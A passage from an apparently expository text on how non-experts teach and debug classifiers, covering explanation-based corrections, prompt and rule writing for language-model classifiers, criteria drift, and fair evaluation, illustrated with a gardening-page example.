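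Choosing λ is difficult as well. Developers normally pick the setting that does best on held-back examples, but if those contain the same misleading cue, a network that relies on the cue may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty is about as large as the error on the labels.

They also suggest a method that doesn't require the expert to mark anything. The software trains one network, then trains another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first one used most, and repeats. The expert then chooses among several networks that rely on different evidence. On the digits, a single repetition was enough to recover ordinary accuracy. Choosing between sets of reasons sounds easier for a gardener than marking pixels, but the researchers didn't test the method with people.

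### Teaching with altered copies

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) presents CAIPI, a method that can work with any learner because it converts corrections into new training examples. The software picks an unlabelled example, predicts its label, and shows the person the prediction with an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects the label. If it is right for the wrong reasons, they mark the parts of the example that shouldn't have mattered. The software then makes copies of the example with those parts changed but the same label, adds them to the training set, and retrains.

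For the tulip article, the software would add a copy without "subscribe", still labelled as gardening, to show the learner that the word isn't necessary. Some linear learners require every gardening page to score at least 1. If the article and its copy both score exactly 1, the weight of "subscribe" must be zero, because the two differ only in that word. But if the article scores 4 and the copy scores 1, both meet the requirement and the weight can stay at 3.

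This weakness appeared in an experiment on the coloured pictures with two possible rules. The copies had little effect on a learner that tends to spread weight over many features, but worked much better on one that tends to use few. If a teacher keeps marking the same cue without any effect, the problem may therefore be the learner, and more marks won't solve it.

On pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners, a network was right on 48% of test pictures without corrections and 82% with one altered copy per training picture. With more copies, it did better than the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. These tests used a simulated person who marked every misleading part and made no mistakes. The students in the email study were much less reliable. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when the corrections come from non-experts.

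### Switching off features, and explaining in words

Marking examples one at a time is slow if the same fault affects thousands of them. *FIND* (2020) describes how people can correct a whole feature that a text network has learned. For each feature, people see a word cloud of the text that activates it and say which class the words suggest. The software compares their answer with the class that the feature supports in the network. For example, if a feature supports "gardening" but its cloud contains words like "subscribe" and "issue", the person can disable it. The software then cuts the feature's connection to the output, leaves the other features unchanged, and retrains only the final layer on the original data.

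A person can disable a feature without reading any training pages, but the correction is imprecise. If the feature responds to both "subscribe" and "compost", disabling it removes its response to both words. The retrained layer can also come to rely on another feature that carries the same cue, so the person has to inspect the explanations again.

A teacher may prefer to write down what is wrong. Newman, Wang and colleagues, in *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, studied what software would have to understand in these explanations. They asked 75 online workers whether pictures showed concepts such as "crossroads" or "nightstand", and collected 1,500 written explanations. In 26% of these, people mentioned things that weren't in the picture. A third of the ideas they mentioned were abstract, such as "style". Only 15% of the explanations used explicit logic, so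 software would often have to guess whether someone meant that all the conditions they listed were necessary or just one.

People's own reasons can also introduce misleading cues. One participant correctly explained that a nightstand is a small table beside a bed, but a classifier that learns to look for the bed will miss nightstands in a furniture shop. The researchers also built 2,243 definitions automatically from things that often appear together, such as a wetsuit with water, a surfboard and the colour black, but only 4.9% of them reached an F1 of 0.5.

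### Explanations that point to the wrong cause

All these methods assume that the explanation shows what the classifier used. CAIPI gets its explanations from LIME, a tool that makes many altered versions of an example, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs. The linear model approximates the classifier only near that example.

Ross and colleagues found a case in which LIME missed a fault they had planted. They joined measurements of iris flowers to unrelated measurements from breast cancer patients, so that either set was enough to predict the class. When they removed the flower measurements from the test data, average accuracy fell from 92% to 81%, which showed that the network depended on them. In the example they present, LIME identified only one measurement as important, and it came from the cancer data. Anyone relying on that explanation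 would have concluded that the network was ignoring the flower measurements, but the input gradients revealed the problem.

Gradients can be close to zero when the classifier is very confident, even for an input that matters. They are also hard to read when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean nothing to a person.

LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction because it chooses the altered versions of the input at random. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts that appeared most often in the explanations, which makes the result more stable but not necessarily correct. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) repeats a later warning from Teso that explanations of this kind can be fragile and unfaithful.

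Even a simple classifier can have a misleading explanation. In the email study, one student complained that "points" was the only word two messages had in common. The classifier had used all the words, but the display showed only the shared ones with the highest weights, so the complaint was a reason to change the display rather than the classifier.

A teacher can test an explanation by changing the page. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a hypothetical user who suspects that a classifier is judging a photograph by its background, removes the background and submits the photograph again. The gardening teacher can likewise delete "subscribe" from the football page. If the score falls from 1 to −2, the explanation was right about that word. If the score doesn't change, the word may not matter, or another word in the footer may be enough to keep the score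 up, so the teacher should also try deleting the whole footer.

Researchers don't yet know how much explanations help with debugging in practice. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, note that researchers often recommend explanations for debugging but have almost never rigorously tested whether they help. They interviewed 18 machine-learning practitioners about faulty image classifiers and found that most didn't use the tools researchers had proposed, and that the practitioners overlooked some kinds of fault. If specialists overlook faults, people without training who have only an explanation to go on probably will too.

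### Trust and frustration

Explanations also affect how much people trust a classifier. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students from an introductory deep-learning course three versions of the same training session. The classifier was supposed to learn to label a small picture positive if its two top corners were white. It made the same predictions in every version, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

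| | No explanations | Explanations reach the right rule | Explanations stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed it had learned to classify correctly | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| Believed it had learned the right rule | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Wanted to check it on ten more pictures | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The students had good reason to lose trust when the explanations stayed wrong, because two correct answers in a row can easily be luck. The last row is more worrying, because the students were least interested in further checks when they trusted the classifier least, yet a check would have shown them whether the fault lay in the classifier or in the explanation. Only 17 people took part, and each saw all three versions, so these figures are only a rough guide. The students also had no way to correct anything, so the study doesn't show how trust changes when people give feedback.

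Information meant to help a person judge a classifier can also influence the labels they give it. When undecided, one AutoCoder user relied on the chart of the classifier's confidence, and another said, "I felt like I HAD to agree with the program." Their labels then repeated the classifier's predictions instead of testing them. To avoid this, the software can hide the classifier's prediction until the user has chosen a label.

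People also get frustrated when they can't see why a classifier is wrong. Several EluciDebug participants who had no explanations called the work annoying or time-consuming, and some asked for the features the other group had. Kulesza and colleagues expected explanations to frustrate people who couldn't use them to correct the classifier, but their experiment couldn't test this because everyone who saw explanations could also edit them. They also cite research on thermostats that learn from their owners, in which people stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect. A teacher who marks "subscribe" as irrelevant and sees it again in the next explanation may also give up.

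## Writing instructions for a language model that classifies

When the classifier is a language model, a teacher can write a correction in ordinary words. The gardening teacher writes "Ignore invitations to subscribe" instead of marking "subscribe" as irrelevant. The first version of the classifier can be a single instruction, or prompt, such as "Accept pages about gardening and reject all others." Software sends the prompt to the model with each page.

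The teacher doesn't need a training set to begin, because the model has already learned a lot about gardening from other text. It will probably accept the page about orchids on a windowsill, even though nobody has given it a word list with "bark" and "misting". Labelled pages are still useful for testing the instruction, and the teacher can include a few in the prompt as examples.

### What becomes of the earlier errors

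The errors described so far have rough counterparts in written instructions. This is only an analogy, because Meek defined his four types for a learner that fits a training set.

| Problem | Gardening example | Resembles | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criterion is missing | The prompt doesn't mention botanical gardens, and the model accepts their visitor pages | Feature blindness | State the criterion |
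| A rule is ambiguous | "Reject shops" could cover a nursery's guide to planting hedges | Concept evolution | Decide the case and reword the rule |
| The model doesn't follow a clear rule | The prompt excludes visitor pages, but the model accepts one | Learner error | Reword the rule, ask about it separately or change the model |
| An example in the prompt has the wrong answer | The prompt presents a football report as a page to accept | Mislabeling error | Correct the example |
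| The model gets a borderline page wrong | The rules are sound but don't settle this page | Boundary error | Add the page as an example |

The first comparison fails because a model that isn't given a criterion can still tell a visitor page from a pruning guide. It guesses the missing criterion, and the guess may be right, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the prompt contains the criterion. Strict feature blindness still occurs when the model never receives the evidence. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wanted to remove irrelevant comments from under a video. The model received the comments but nothing about the video.

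Unlike concept evolution, an ambiguous rule can cause errors even when the teacher has settled on a concept. Another participant saw a clear difference between minor insults and attacks that do real harm, but couldn't get the model to separate them. A teacher can tell the two problems apart by labelling the disputed page themselves. If they hesitate, they need to settle the concept before they edit the wording.

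The comparison with learner errors is the weakest. Unlike a consistent learner, a language model may get a page wrong even when the prompt contains that page and its answer. One participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, and the model still let that comment through. Nothing like an invalidation set can prove that the model can't follow an instruction. People can only try other wordings, and the eleventh may work after ten have failed.

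A language model can also give different answers to the same page on different runs. To reduce this variation, *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) runs the model five times on each batch of comments, in a different order each time, and takes the majority answer. If the model is right about a comment 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But voting can't correct a misreading. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time.

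### Labels, rules and prompts compared

The 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues compared prompts with two older ways of teaching a classifier. Its 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no programming experience. They imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted many comments. Each person first labelled 100 comments "keep" or "remove" as a personal test set, then spent 15 minutes with each of the three systems, in random order.

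In the first system, they labelled comments that uncertainty sampling picked. In the second, they wrote rules from word lists, and software suggested similar words. A rule could, for example, remove comments that contain both an insult and a political term unless they also mention gun rights. In the third, they wrote a prompt for each kind of comment they didn't want, with examples if they wished, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 applied the prompts.

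| Difference in final score | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | 0.074 | 0.205* | 0.141* |
| Prompts minus rules | 0.001 | −0.023 | 0.232* | 0.105* |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | 0.097* | −0.027 | 0.036 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant differences. Prompts clearly did best on recall and F1, but accuracy was the same for all three methods, so prompts must also have removed more harmless comments. Suppose someone wants 35 of 100 comments removed. A set of rules removes 15 of them and 12 harmless comments, while a prompt removes 23 of them and 20 harmless comments. Both classify 68 comments correctly. The prompt's recall is 0.23 higher and its F1 0.11 higher, much like the measured differences, but it removes eight more harmless comments. Some participants would have accepted that. Others worried more about losing harmless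 comments, including one who didn't want to end up in an echo chamber.

Prompts were also the fastest method. On average, people reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and read only 53 comments, compared with 133 for labelling and 127 for rules. Reading fewer comments matters when they are abusive. The timer excluded the model's computing time, so people actually spent longer.

The prompts' recall levelled off after the first few minutes, and their precision stopped rising even earlier. One likely reason is that participants preferred to write prompts for new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing the prompts they had. Since the system applied each prompt separately, a new prompt could remove more comments but couldn't restore any that another prompt had removed.

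The best of the three methods for starting a classifier depended on what the person already knew. Labelling was easiest for people with a vague feeling about what they disliked, and participants rated it the least demanding and least frustrating method. People who could describe a general category, such as threats of violence, found prompts easiest. For a specific topic or event, such as a bombing that someone doesn't want to read about, a short list of words was enough.

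No method made refinement easy. With rules, people could see which word had caused a mistake, but a word list often couldn't express the exception they needed. With labels, they couldn't aim a correction at a particular mistake. Many people who were stuck on a prompt fell back on the other two methods, listing forbidden words in it or pasting in comments the model had got wrong. People had no clear favourite when asked which system they would use in real life.

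Newer models would probably follow the prompts better than the 2023 model did. But people would still find it hard to work out what they want and say it precisely, and many of these participants got stuck on that.

### Criteria that change while people grade

In an early study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) looked at how people who weren't AI experts tested prompts. According to a summary in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), people new to prompting drew broad conclusions from single failures and threw out prompts that might have been good, even though their tool supported systematic testing.

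Shankar and colleagues then found a problem that better testing habits don't solve. They asked nine developers to grade a language model's answers and build automatic checks that would agree with their grades. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or organisations from a tweet. The developers needed criteria to grade the answers, but they discovered some of them only through grading. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

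Some developers added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two people first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of them also gave bad grades to answers they no longer thought were bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

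This is close to concept evolution, but the second form carries an extra risk, because the criterion moves towards what the model already does. Suppose a teacher agrees with the model on 14 of 20 pages, then reviews the six disagreements and changes three of their own labels to match the model's. Agreement rises from 70% to 85%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The new labels may be better, but the rise isn't evidence of a better classifier. A teacher can guard against this by writing down the reason for each change and asking whether they would have made it without seeing the model's answer.

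The nine developers all had experience building products with language models, so expertise doesn't prevent criteria drift. It also doesn't make prompts quick to finish. One of five practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* had spent two months adjusting prompts before settling for the result.

Newer tools allow for changing criteria by helping people revise the prompt and the test cases together. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* presents a system in which a language model invents cases that the current prompt may handle badly. When the user marks an answer as wrong, the system asks for the reason, generates three similar cases for the user to label, and proposes a new line for the prompt. It then runs the new prompt on every case collected so far and shows the old and new answers side by side.

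Sixteen students used this system for ten minutes to write a moderation policy, and spent another ten minutes on a similar task with a plain prompt editor. After each task they labelled 20 real comments according to the policy they had in mind. The classifiers they wrote with the system agreed better with these labels, with an average F1 of 0.69 against 0.56 for the plain editor. Nine students put concrete examples in their instructions when using the system, and two did in the plain editor. Four students' edits in the plain editor didn't change the model's answer to any of the 20 comments.

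That is fairly good evidence that structure helps, though the test was small. It is weaker evidence about complete beginners, because all the students had taken a university course in AI or had equivalent experience.

Promptimizer gives the user more control over automatic prompt rewriting. Each prompt has a general description, a list of what to include, a list of what to leave out and four examples. When the user finds mistakes, the software looks for what they have in common, asks the user to confirm its interpretation, and proposes changes to the part of the prompt that seems to have caused them. Sixteen social-media users all preferred this to a fully automatic method for revising a filter. The resulting classifiers performed about equally well, so the benefit to users was control and a prompt they could understand.

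### Turning mistakes into written rules

A teacher with a few hundred labelled examples can have a language model write the classification rules. *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ERGO, which starts with a prompt that only lists the possible labels. ERGO uses the prompt to classify 20 training examples, then gives a language model both the right and the wrong answers. The model has to work out which labels the classifier confuses and why, write rules to separate them, and rewrite the whole prompt. ERGO repeats this with the next 20 examples, and finally keeps the version of the prompt that did best on a separate set of labelled examples.

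One test used a collection of questions sorted by the type of answer they require. The collection puts questions about companies and other organisations under "human beings", a convention that can't be guessed from the label's name. ERGO inferred it from one misclassified question, about a Japanese electronics company, and wrote a rule that corrected the classification of more than 25 test questions. Written rules work best for gaps like this, where the missing criterion can be stated in one sentence.

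On those questions, ERGO was 90.0% accurate, compared with 89.3% for a prompt containing 20 varied examples. On newsgroup messages with 20 overlapping topics, ERGO scored 66.8% and the examples 70.8%. Across eight datasets, both methods averaged 85.6%. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend starting with varied examples and turning to rules if the remaining errors share a cause. A teacher who needs to explain the classifier to other people may prefer the rules anyway.

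In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a rulebook in which each rule makes sense on its own. The classifier gives a default answer unless a rule applies. When a rule gives the wrong answer for an example, a language model proposes an exception to the rule. When no rule applies and the default is wrong, the language model describes what the rulebook missed and writes a new rule.

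Suppose the gardening classifier rejects pages by default, and its only rule is "Accept pages about gardens." The rule wrongly accepts the botanical garden's visitor page, so the method adds the exception "unless the page only helps people plan a visit". No rule applies to the orchid page, so the method writes one for house plants.

The software keeps every rule it has written and looks for a small set that works well together. It first records the answer each rule gives on each test example. With 20 rules and 1,000 examples, that takes 20,000 answers from the language model. The software can then score any of the 2^20 (about a million) possible sets of rules without running the model again.

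The table shows how the rulebook affected macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The tasks were to decide whether a contract supports a statement, to predict from a research paper's reviews whether it was accepted, and to predict whether a patient would return to hospital.

| Task | GPT-4.1 mini, no rulebook | GPT-4.1 mini, rulebook | Qwen3-4B, no rulebook | Qwen3-4B, rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
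| Contracts | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.668 | 0.640 |
| Paper reviews | 0.789 | 0.795 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Hospital patients | 0.517 | 0.597 | 0.517 | 0.561 |

GPT-4.1 mini improved on all three tasks, though only slightly on the reviews. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, got worse on two of them. Written rules appear to help only if the model can apply them, so a teacher who moves a prompt to a cheaper model should retest it.

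Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, write rules for pairs of labels that a model often mixes up, such as "Women's Western Wear" and "Women's Ethnic Wear" in a shop's catalogue. For each misclassified product, a language model identifies the evidence for the right label. It then condenses this evidence into one rule for the pair. On a catalogue with 351 categories, adding the rules raised macro-F1 from 74.2% to 76.7%.

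Two smaller networks that learned directly from all the labelled products did better still, at 80.0% and 81.7%. With only a tenth of the labels, or about three per category, they fell to 23.2% and 31.8%, while the method with rules still scored 70.2%. Rules are therefore most attractive to people with few labels, as most gardeners are.

The three researchers also judged 50 of the generated rules, looking at examples of both labels, and accepted 87.3% on average. That is 19 rejections in 150 judgements, so between seven and 19 of the 50 rules were rejected by at least one researcher. A typical judge would reject about five rules in a prompt with 40 of them. People who hadn't designed the method might be stricter, and Gupta and colleagues advise having experts in the subject approve the rules wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

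All three methods treat the labels as correct. If the gardening teacher has relabelled only some of the botanical-garden pages, a language model that has to explain why their labels differ will probably invent a plausible rule. The teacher should therefore check the labels behind a new rule before accepting it.

### Classifiers that take a policy as input

Social-media platforms often let users adjust how strictly a ready-made classifier filters a fixed concept, such as racism. This doesn't help someone who defines the concept differently from the platform. A policy-following classifier receives the definition, called a policy, along with each text, so a moderator can change what the classifier does by editing the policy. General-purpose language models can work this way, and some open safety models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are designed for it.

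The main danger is that the model largely ignores the policy and applies its own idea of what is harmful. A teacher can check for this by giving it two policies that disagree. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* describes simulated moderators whose views would suit this test. One values civility and rejects every insult, while another values free expression and tolerates a harsh tone but rejects threats and extreme hate speech. A comment that calls the canteen's cook a clown should fail under the first policy and pass under the second. If the model rejects it both times, rewording one line of the policy may have little effect.

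Some classifiers learn from a policy but don't receive it when they classify. In Zhou and colleagues' full method, for example, a large model uses the rulebook to write explanations for the training examples, and Qwen3-4B learns from these and then from further practice. The trained model is more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini with the rulebook on all three tasks, including contracts, where it scores 0.851. But editing a rule has no effect until someone retrains the model, so the method is a poor fit for a teacher whose concept is still changing.

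### Instruction bugs

The most common bug in written instructions is probably a rule that fixes only one example. A teacher may write "Accept pages about growing mushrooms in coffee grounds", and the next week the model rejects a page about growing them on logs. Automatic methods can create the same problem by pasting every misclassified example into the prompt.

The remedy is to write down the reason for the correction and try it on similar cases before changing the prompt. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* tested this with its simulated moderators. One round of revision without reasons or similar cases raised accuracy on real comments from 40.3% to 42.8%, while a round with both raised it to 50.2%. Further rounds brought smaller gains, and accuracy levelled off at about 59%.

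A rule can also be too broad. ERGO learned from one set of comments that profanity alone isn't hate speech. This was correct for most of them, but the classifier then missed slurs against women. Giving the rule-writing model some correct answers along with the mistakes reduces this risk, because the correct answers show which classifications the new rule shouldn't change. A teacher can similarly reread a few pages that the classifier already gets right before adding a rule.

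**Rules that conflict.** "Reject pages that sell things" and "Accept pages that give growing advice" both apply to the nursery's guide to planting hedges. If the prompt doesn't specify which rule takes priority, the model may apply one to this page and the other to the next. The teacher can find such conflicts by asking the model about each rule separately and looking for pages where both apply. They can then add an exception to one rule, such as "Reject pages that sell things unless they also explain how to grow a plant". Zhou and colleagues settle conflicts with a fixed order of priority among the labels. This is predictable, but an order that suits the nursery may be wrong for a furniture shop that adds two lines about watering.

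An edit can also cause errors in cases that were right before, including ones it doesn't mention. Suppose a new sentence corrects the answers for six of 200 test pages but makes five others wrong. Accuracy rises from 85% to 85.5%, and a teacher who looks only at the six pages they meant to fix will think the edit was a complete success. As with any other update to a classifier, they should rerun it on every page they have checked and read the ones whose answers changed.

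The labels on those pages need updating too. Once the teacher decides that botanical gardens don't count, every test page about one needs a new label. Otherwise the next run will count the classifier's correct answers as mistakes, and the teacher may undo a good edit.

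## Judging the classifier and deciding when to stop

Before deciding to stop, the teacher needs to know how often the classifier is right on the thousands of pages nobody has read. Rerunning it on pages the teacher has already checked doesn't show this, though it does show which answers a repair has changed.

### How experienced teachers work

In *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019) watched people build classifiers with MATE, a tool based on the 2017 loop. MATE's users search a collection of 90,000 news articles and blog posts, label some of them and write word lists as features.

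In Wall and colleagues' first study, six members of the group that had developed the method each spent 35 minutes on a classifier for articles about film and television. On average, they labelled 69 articles and wrote seven word lists. The researchers divided the work into four phases.

- **Cold start.** Most experts found relevant articles by keyword, and some drew random ones to get irrelevant articles. They wrote rough word lists and didn't yet worry about training errors.
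- **Boundary.** While the classifier's scores still failed to separate the two classes, the experts labelled the articles it was least certain about.
- **Challenge.** Once the classes were well separated, they switched between search methods and tried to break the classifier.
- **Testing.** They stopped teaching, fetched a batch of articles that the classifier accepted, and counted how many were right.

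After the cold start, experts alternated between labelling and writing features, and reviewed errors whenever the display of labelled articles changed noticeably. Nobody fixed every training error at once, which the 2017 procedure would require. Most tolerated errors on up to a fifth of their labels. They wrote a list of political words when the classifier wrongly accepted a White House press release, and a list for studios when it wrongly rejected an article about film studios. Four of the six tested new lists by reading articles that contained the words.

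Only one of the six did any testing. The other five said testing was important but they had run out of time. If people with years of practice skip testing when they are short of time, people without machine-learning training probably will too.

### Nine right out of ten

The experts tested the classifier by looking at ten articles it had accepted, and felt more confident if nine were right. This check measures precision but not recall, so a classifier that misses many articles it should accept can still pass.

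Suppose 1,800 of 90,000 pages are about gardening. A narrow classifier accepts 300 pages, of which 270 are about gardening. A broader one accepts 2,400, of which 1,350 are.

| Classifier | Accepted | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 300 | 270 | 90% | 15% | 0.26 | 98.3% |
| Broad | 2,400 | 1,350 | 56% | 75% | 0.64 | 98.3% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 0 | 98.0% |

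A teacher who opens ten accepted pages will find about nine right with the cautious classifier and five or six with the broad one. They will probably keep the cautious one, even though it misses 1,530 gardening pages. Accuracy doesn't help either, because almost all the pages are irrelevant and rejecting them counts as correct.

Ten pages are also too few to estimate precision accurately. If nine of the ten are right, the usual 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 56% to nearly 100%.

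### Drawing a fair test

A high score on the training set doesn't show how well the classifier will do on new pages, because the learner picked its weights to fit those labels and a high score is almost guaranteed. Holding back some of the labelled pages for testing doesn't help much if the teacher found them all by searching. If every gardening page came from a search for "pruning" or "seedling", the held-back pages contain those words too, and neither set has a page about orchids that uses neither word.

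The mix of pages in the held-back set will also differ from the mix in the full collection. Suppose the set has 50 gardening pages and 50 others, and the classifier accepts 45 of the gardening pages and one of the others. Its precision on that set is 98%. At the same error rates, it would accept 1,620 gardening pages and 1,764 others from the full collection, and its precision would be 48%.

For a fair test, the teacher draws pages at random from those the classifier will have to sort, labels them without seeing its predictions, and keeps them out of training. In their comparison of labels, rules and prompts, Wang and colleagues drew the test comments at random and had participants label them first, so no classifier could influence those labels. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the test comments first might have influenced what people taught. They had also chosen the collection so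 that about half the comments were toxic by an automatic measure, which means the scores wouldn't carry over to a channel with few such comments.

Random sampling works poorly for rare concepts. Of 500 random pages from the gardening collection, only about ten would be relevant, and a recall figure based on ten pages is nearly useless. The teacher can do better by sampling accepted and rejected pages separately, then shuffling them together so that the teacher doesn't know which group each page came from while labelling.

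With the cautious classifier, they might label 100 accepted pages and 600 rejected ones. If 90 of the accepted pages are right, about 270 of the 300 are. If ten of the rejected pages turn out to be about gardening, the estimate of missed pages is

(10 / 600) × 89,700 ≈ 1,495,

and estimated recall is 270 / (270 + 1,495), or 15%. Ten is a small number, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from 9% to 27%. That is imprecise, but it rules out the 90% that the quick check might suggest. The price is 700 labels, or about three hours at 15 seconds each, when the experts had labelled 69 articles to build a whole classifier. Simard and colleagues' picture of a teacher who needs only a few hundred labels leaves out this cost.

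### Were the beginners as good as the experts?

In the second MATE study, 24 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning had 45 minutes to build a classifier for articles about travel. They had first watched about 15 minutes of video and scored at least 80% on a quiz, which they could retake. A hidden researcher, following fixed rules, sent half of them suggestions based on the experts' habits, such as switching to another search method. Three experts did the same task without suggestions.

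| Group | People | Average labels | Average word lists | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 | 91 | 11 | 0.29 |
| Beginners with suggestions | 12 | 72 | 11 | 0.24 |
| Beginners without suggestions | 12 | 64 | 12 | 0.22 |

Wall and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that the beginners' classifiers were "comparable" to the experts'. The experts' median was 22% higher than that of the beginners with suggestions and 31% higher than that of the other beginners. Wall and colleagues report no statistical test of beginners against experts, and they describe the three experts as only an anecdotal baseline.

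The scores are also all low, which makes differences in skill hard to see. Wall and colleagues attribute the low scores to the short sessions, and they are probably partly right. But they don't say how many of the articles were about travel. If it was 13%, a classifier that accepted everything would have scored 0.23. They also needed a correct label for each of the 90,000 articles, and the only labels they describe are the categories of the sites the articles came from. If they used those, a travel article on a finance site counted as irrelevant, and wrong labels account for some of the low scores.

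The suggestions made no significant difference to F1 (p = 0.34), but with 12 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a moderate harm (0.4 standard deviations) to a large benefit (1.2). To show that the suggestions had no meaningful effect, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference to ignore, then collect enough data to rule out larger ones. According to the paper's abstract, people with suggestions found the work less demanding, but none of the differences in ratings was significant either.

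Beginners who wrote more word lists tended to have worse classifiers (r = −0.47). Wall and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would be evidence against the claim that a teacher's features are "immune to over-training". It is just as plausible that people kept adding lists because their classifiers were doing badly.

The study does show that people can learn to operate such a tool in under an hour and mostly enjoy it. Several participants compared it to a game.

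### What non-specialists count as good enough

The MATE sessions had a set task and a time limit. In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) asked people about models they had built for their own purposes. They interviewed 14 people without a degree in machine learning or a related subject and ten consultants hired by such people, and surveyed another 98. Most of the non-specialists were trained software engineers, which gave them an advantage over people without technical training.

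Almost all of these non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success, and stopped when it looked good enough. None mentioned overfitting. In several cases they put a model into use without realising that it might be biased or fail on new data. When a model did badly, the only remedy most of them knew was to add more data. None had ever removed or simplified a feature.

The consultants started with a simple model and changed one thing at a time, "so when it breaks you know why". They set checkpoints where they would stop the work if the data was poor, and they watched a model for weeks after release.

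The non-specialists' standard was sometimes appropriate. One man built a classifier that recognised household noises, such as a microwave finishing. It worked only in his own home, but he didn't need it anywhere else. A low standard is reasonable when the builder is the only user and notices every mistake, but not when a paralegal uses the classifier to decide which of 90,000 documents will go unread.

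All the interviewed non-specialists said they had no doubts about their models, and they trusted the results more than the consultants did. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested explanations in a no-code tool and reported that novices also tended to trust the system more readily than experts did.

In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied how people devise their own tests. The researchers asked 100 online workers to teach a phone to tell three similar objects apart, such as three jars of spice. Each person took 90 training photos and 15 test photos, then had a second attempt. The researchers asked for a recogniser that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", and offered a bonus for one that did.

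| Varied in at least some photos | First training | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the object | 65 people | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 49 |
| Background | 39 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 6 |
| Nothing | 23 | 30 |

People tested their recognisers on less varied photos than they had used to teach them, and 30 tested only one kind of photo. Asked what they would do differently next time, 22 said they would change nothing or couldn't think of anything. Those 22 people's recognisers averaged an F1 of 0.98 on their own test photos. The average across all participants was 0.746 on the first attempt and 0.749 on the second.

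Nobody knows how good the recognisers were, because everyone had different objects and there was no common test. The 0.98 may reflect good teaching or easy photos. *TofuML* (2025), which presents a device for teaching sound classifiers, also didn't measure performance, because test data couldn't be set up for each participant. When a concept is personal, only the person teaching it can make the test, and a poor test also misdirects the next repair. *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) points out that users of interactive tools rely on their own assessment to decide what to improve.

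### Natural and optimal teaching

Teachers who don't know which examples the learner still needs can't easily tell when to stop. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, measured this in a task simple enough to have a known best answer. Online workers taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. In one version, faces had 16 features with two forms each, and a face was "angry" if it had a certain eyebrow and a certain mouth. The learner kept every rule of this kind that fitted the examples so far, and answered "not sure" unless all the remaining rules agreed.

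Four examples are enough to identify a rule that depends only on the eyebrow and mouth. After one angry face, any subset of its 16 features might be the rule, which leaves 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities. A second angry face, with the same eyebrow and mouth but the other 14 features reversed, proves that none of those 14 matters and leaves four possible rules. A face with only the eyebrow wrong, labelled "not angry", reduces them to two, and a face with only the mouth wrong, also labelled "not angry", leaves one. Many people instead changed irrelevant features one at a time. Each such example only halves the possibilities, so they would need 14 examples to rule out the features that the second face rules out at once.

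Eighty people taught the robot without advice, with different faces and numbers of features. They could test it whenever they liked and were told to stop when they thought it had learned the concept. Sixty-three stopped too early, when more than one rule was still possible. Only one person taught with the fewest possible examples.

Another 80 people received the best method as a series of steps. Forty-one of them narrowed the robot down to a single rule. After as many examples as an ideal teacher would need, their robots classified 82% of faces correctly on average, compared with 39% for the people without advice. Only 17 people followed the steps perfectly, but 57 reported no problems, so many made mistakes without noticing.

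In a follow-up, people received only a general hint to choose a wide variety of angry faces, along with other faces that were almost angry. This also helped, but less, and some participants complained that they couldn't tell when the task was over. When the task was to distinguish photographs of polar bears from those of other animals, a similar hint improved the first few examples, but people without it caught up by the end.

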